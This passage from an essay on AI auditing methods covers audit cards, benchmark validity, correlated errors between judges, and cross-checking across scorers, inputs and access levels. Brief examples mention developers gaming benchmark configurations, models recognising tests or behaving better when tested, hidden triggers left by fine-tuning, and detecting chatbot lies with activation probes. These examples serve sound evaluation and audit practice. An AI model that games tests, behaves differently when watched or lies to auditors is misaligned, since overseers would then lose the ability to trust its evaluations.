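
The configuration is only part of what a reader needs to interpret an audit. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary with six kinds of information:

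- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how the auditors were selected and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

The card should also justify the main choices and list the assumptions and limitations. It would be useful to include a condition that makes the results expire, such as substantial further training. Readers would then know when a hosted model had changed too much for the audit to apply, provided the company disclosed the change.

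Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 for what they evaluated and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how auditors were selected and paid. Thirteen reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about selection or pay. Many reports came from developers that had tested their own models, so the question of how they chose an outside auditor may not always have applied. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were.

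Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), written from a developer's point of view, explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company warns that existing evaluations can be hard to reproduce and that results can change with the order of the answer options. The company advises developers to document their configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Its three priorities are to define what to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty.

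Defining the measurement in advance addresses a problem that disclosure can't solve. Li and colleagues offer a template for recording configurations, but they note that someone who chooses which configurations to report can still game it. A developer could try all 48 configurations on XSTest, pick one that ranks its own model first, and document it fully enough for another team to reproduce the result.

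## Cross-axis validation

Cross-axis validation checks a finding against evidence that is unlikely to contain the same error. An axis is any part of the audit the auditor can change, such as the scorer or the inputs. Researchers usually call this practice triangulation, and psychologists have called its two main requirements convergent and discriminant validity since the 1950s.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

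Psychologists often try to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a construct. No outside standard can settle whether a test measures anxiety, so its developers have to combine many imperfect pieces of evidence.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an example in which scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Other results favour anxiety, because the scores correlate at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with the students' social class or career aims, whereas a test of ambition would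 probably have correlated with career aims.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two requirements for validating a measure. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and a measure of one trait should not agree too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). Both are necessary because every score reflects the method as well as the trait. For example, two questionnaires on unrelated subjects may correlate because some people tend to answer yes.

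To separate the trait from the method, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. One example from Campbell and Fiske is a 1937 study of hunger and thirst in rats. The experimenter used an obstruction box, where a rat must cross a barrier to reach food or water, and an activity wheel, which records how much it runs. The table shows the correlations between the measures.

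| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait | 0.58 (hunger, box), 0.83 (hunger, wheel), 0.92 (thirst, wheel) | 0.48 (hunger), 0.33 (thirst) |
| Different traits | 0.54 (box), 0.87 (wheel) | 0.31 and 0.35 |

The hunger measures correlate at 0.48, which shows some convergence because measures that share neither trait nor method correlate at only 0.31 and 0.35. The thirst measures correlate at 0.33, which doesn't show convergence. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlate at 0.87, about as closely as each wheel measure correlates with a repeat of itself. The wheel therefore barely distinguishes hungry rats from thirsty ones, and may mostly record how active each rat is. A researcher who only repeated the wheel test would find it very reliable and miss this problem.

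### A bias test that tracks reasoning

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both requirements to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (17 for capabilities and 39 for safety) and grouped the benchmarks by what they are meant to measure. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order, and a reasoning benchmark should rank them less similarly.

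Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because those from different groups, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as those from the same group. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject, much like the two measures on the activity wheel.

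The models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ, the social stereotype test from Li and colleagues' self-audit, were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A developer might therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased. This matters because companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model, according to Desai and colleagues.

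Two good bias benchmarks may rank models differently because one tests gender stereotypes and the other tests racial ones. Tests of separate abilities could also correlate strongly because the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Height and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages for a similar reason, since both increase with age.

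### Choosing an axis

Campbell and Fiske advise researchers to vary the source of the data, the situation, the observers and the scoring procedure. An AI auditor has similar options.

| Axis | Possible change | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | People read the answers instead of a judge model | The judge reacts to apologies |
| Inputs | Prompts based on real conversations replace invented ones | The model recognises the test |
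| Level of access | The auditor examines activations, weights or training data as well as behaviour | The model hides the problem in its answers |
| Auditor | Another team uses its own tools | The first team's code has a bug |

Suppose an auditor suspects that a customer's fine-tuning removed a chatbot's safeguards. The auditor could send the chatbot harmful requests, compare its activations on those requests before and after fine-tuning, look for unusual changes in its weights, or search the customer's data for harmful examples. The behavioural test could miss a hidden trigger, and the search could miss data that looks harmless, but it would be harder for one error to affect all four checks.

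A second axis counts as validation only if the error that could have produced the first result could not also produce the second. In the running case, having people read a random sample of the answers would count, but using new prompts on the same topics would not, because the same judge would raise the same kind of false alarms.

The auditor has to identify the likely error before choosing which axis to change. For example, if the auditor worries that the chatbot behaves better during tests, human reviewers can't help, because they would be reading the same well-behaved answers. New inputs might expose the problem.

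### What agreement is worth

The usual argument for trusting two tools that agree has four steps:

1. Both tools report the same problem.
2. Each tool seldom raises a false alarm.
3. The tools' errors are independent, so both are very unlikely to raise a false alarm on the same case.
4. Therefore, the problem is probably real.

Auditors often measure each tool's false-alarm rate but take independence for granted. If each tool has a false-alarm rate of f and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

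chance that both flag a clean case = f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

If two tools each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the chance that both raise a false alarm is 0.05², or 0.25%. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the chance is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 3.1%, more than 12 times as high. When one tool raises a false alarm, the other then does the same 62% of the time instead of 5%.

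Suppose the auditor in the running case adds a second judge with the same error rates as the first and counts only answers that both flag. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.6 between the judges on both harmful and harmless answers.

| | One judge | Two judges, independent errors | Two judges, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 81 | 86 |
| Harmless answers flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 25 | 307 |
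| Precision | 15% | 77% | 22% |

A second judge makes a flag far more trustworthy if its errors are independent of the first judge's, but barely helps if they are correlated. Even with independent judges, most of the answers that both flag can be harmless when harmful answers are rare. If only 0.1% of the answers were harmful, only about a quarter of those flagged by both judges would be harmful.

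The same problem affects clean results. If two tools each detect 60% of real problems, 16% of problems would escape both tools if their misses were independent, but 30% would if the misses correlated at 0.6.

Auditors can measure the correlation between the tools' errors by running both on the same clean controls. When each tool flags 50 of 1,000 harmless answers, their flags should overlap on two or three answers if the errors are independent, and on about 31 if the correlation is 0.6. The overlap can be large, as when the four safety judges nearly unanimously mislabelled answers to some requests.

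### An image benchmark with the images removed

Degtiarev and colleagues used several axes to audit MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option multiple-choice questions about images. The benchmark's creators had removed questions that language models could answer without the picture. The researchers used InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano to test whether any such questions remained.

Three models answered each question twice, first normally and then with every image removed. On 303 questions (20.2%), their average accuracy was the same in both runs. Many of these ties would occur even if the two results were unrelated, because the average of three models on a question can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The ties therefore don't show that a fifth of the questions can be answered without their images.

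To estimate how many ties chance would produce, the researchers used a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the results from the run without images among the questions, using the same shuffle for all three models.
2. Count the ties again.
3. Repeat this 999 times and compare the counts with the real one.

Shuffling keeps each model's overall accuracy without images the same but breaks the link between its two results on the same question. Ties averaged 17.0% across the shuffles, so the real share of 20.2% exceeded chance by only 3.2 percentage points. No shuffle produced a share that high, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles.

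The 3.2-point excess is not the share of questions that models can answer from the text alone. All three models were wrong on 164 of the 303 tied questions, both with and without the image, and all three were right without it on only 26. The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), where a model might use general knowledge instead of the picture. There was no excess in coarse perception.

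Refusals also complicate the result. Without images, gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, so the audit may partly measure how willing a model is to guess. Leaving that model out raised the excess to 7.7 points.

A separate check tested the answer key for errors. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer from the models was the same option, but the key listed a different one. These conflicts were most common in perception questions and least common in mathematics and reasoning. The first check showed a different pattern across categories, which is useful evidence that the two checks detect different problems. If both had only detected hard questions, they would probably have flagged the same categories.

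However, unanimity is weak evidence that the key is wrong. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% or 27% after shuffling. Some of this agreement could come from errors in the key, but models also tend to make the same mistakes. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore treat the 134 questions as candidates for human review.

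They also replaced the original audit's scorer, which used GPT-4o mini to extract and judge the answers, with code that looked for an exact option letter. This changed the category of 122 questions (8.1%), but many of the changes cancelled out, so the share of questions in each category, such as those that need the image, moved by at most 2.1 percentage points. All 122 changes came from gpt-5-nano, which wrote about 10% of its answers in prose that the letter-matching code couldn't read.

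The close match between the scorers is good evidence that errors in reading the answers didn't cause the main result. But it can't reveal errors in the answer key, because both scorers used the same key.

The researchers also found that an earlier version of their software had copied correct options from the answer key into the record of the models' answers. A unanimous conflict requires every readable answer to differ from the key, so the copied answers reduced the number of conflicts from 134 to 12. Comparing the two scorers would not reveal such a bug if both read the altered record.

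Finally, Degtiarev and colleagues tried the audit on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes-or-no questions whose creators had labelled which ones depend on the image. The share of ties again exceeded chance, by 5.4 points (p = 0.001). But when the researchers ranked questions by how much the image improved accuracy, the ranking separated the two labelled groups no better than guessing (AUC 0.49). The low p-value was evidence that the pattern wasn't due to chance, but not that the audit could identify which questions depend on the image. The researchers recommend against using the audit on yes-or-no tests.

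### Reading a disagreement

When two measures of the same construct disagree, their correlation alone can't show why. Cronbach and Meehl note that the error may be in either test or in the idea of the construct. Campbell and Fiske add that both methods may be inadequate, or that what looked like one trait may be several.

Suppose an auditor checks 500 of a chatbot's conversations for lies. A behavioural test, which compares its statements with known facts, finds none. A probe on its activations flags 40. The probe may be raising false alarms, the behavioural test may be missing lies, or the probe may detect something else, such as the subject of lying. The auditor can test these explanations with three new sets of conversations:

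- **Confirmed lies:** if the behavioural test misses many of these, its clean result means little.
- **Honest conversations on ordinary subjects:** if the probe flags about 8% of these, false alarms can explain all 40 flags.
- **Honest conversations about liars, such as a story about a con artist:** if the probe flags most of these but few ordinary ones, it probably detects the subject.

More than one explanation may be true. Another result can also help when a single number can be interpreted in two ways. For example, Qwen's near-chance accuracy helped clarify what its unchanging BBQ answers meant.

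When two measures disagree, the more familiar one can be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first judged by touch. People accepted thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch, but later trusted them more than touch because they gave more consistent results and fitted other physical measurements better. Similarly, when a judge disagrees with human labels, the labels may be wrong.

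Interpretability research has a similar difficulty with circuits, the sets of connections inside a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that defensible choices in the analysis lead to different circuits. These circuits scored 0.27 on a measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the search had found some real structure. But the circuits still differed considerably in function.

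*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits that produced equivalent outputs, though some had as little as 37% of their combined connections in common. A transfer test, which takes a circuit found on one group of inputs and tries it on the others, revealed the equivalence. Comparing only the lists of connections would have suggested that the model used separate mechanisms. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since *Explanation Multiplicity* covers only one model and one task, but together they show why an auditor can't interpret low overlap without testing whether the circuits do the same job.

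### Objections

The most obvious objections to cross-axis validation are cost and access. Human review is slow, and outside auditors often can't get a model's weights or training data. Degtiarev and colleagues kept their costs down by reusing saved answers, so the only new model runs were the ones without images. But even a cheap second tool may be a poor use of money. In the running case, adding a second judge with correlated errors raised precision only to 22%. The improvement in the first judge's specificity considered earlier would raise it much more.

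Auditors can also choose their axes after seeing the results, which creates the same risk as searching among many explanations. If ten independent checks each have a 5% chance of supporting a false finding, the chance that at least one will support it is 40%. Interpretability researchers have even more freedom. *Explanation Multiplicity* lists eight choices in a search for circuits, including the metric, the prompts and the size threshold. Just two options for each would allow 256 possible analyses.

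Committing to a test in advance limits this freedom. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes that researchers derive a prediction from a claimed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and check it on models that weren't used to form the claim. An auditor can similarly write down the second test, the result that would count against the finding, and the threshold for that result before running the test.

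A harder objection is that no general rule exists for combining conflicting results. When two tools measure the same property and the auditor knows their error rates, the auditor can combine their results using probability theory. In the running case, an answer that one judge flags and the other passes has about a 1.9% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for an answer chosen at random. This figure is the same whether the judges' errors are independent or correlate at 0.6, provided the correlation is equal for harmful and harmless answers.

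That calculation doesn't work when a probe and a behavioural test may measure different things. Averaging their results would hide the disagreement, and a majority vote would favour whichever kind of tool the auditor had used most often. Campbell and Fiske declined to recommend a summary statistic for their tables, arguing that researchers should use the tables to decide which methods to replace and which concepts to define better. An audit report can likewise give each result separately, with the errors that could explain it.

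Discriminant evidence is also never complete. As Campbell and Fiske note, researchers can show that a measure differs from the measures they compared it with, but not that it differs from every other trait. An auditor who has shown that a lie detector doesn't respond to stories about liars still doesn't know whether it responds to sarcasm.
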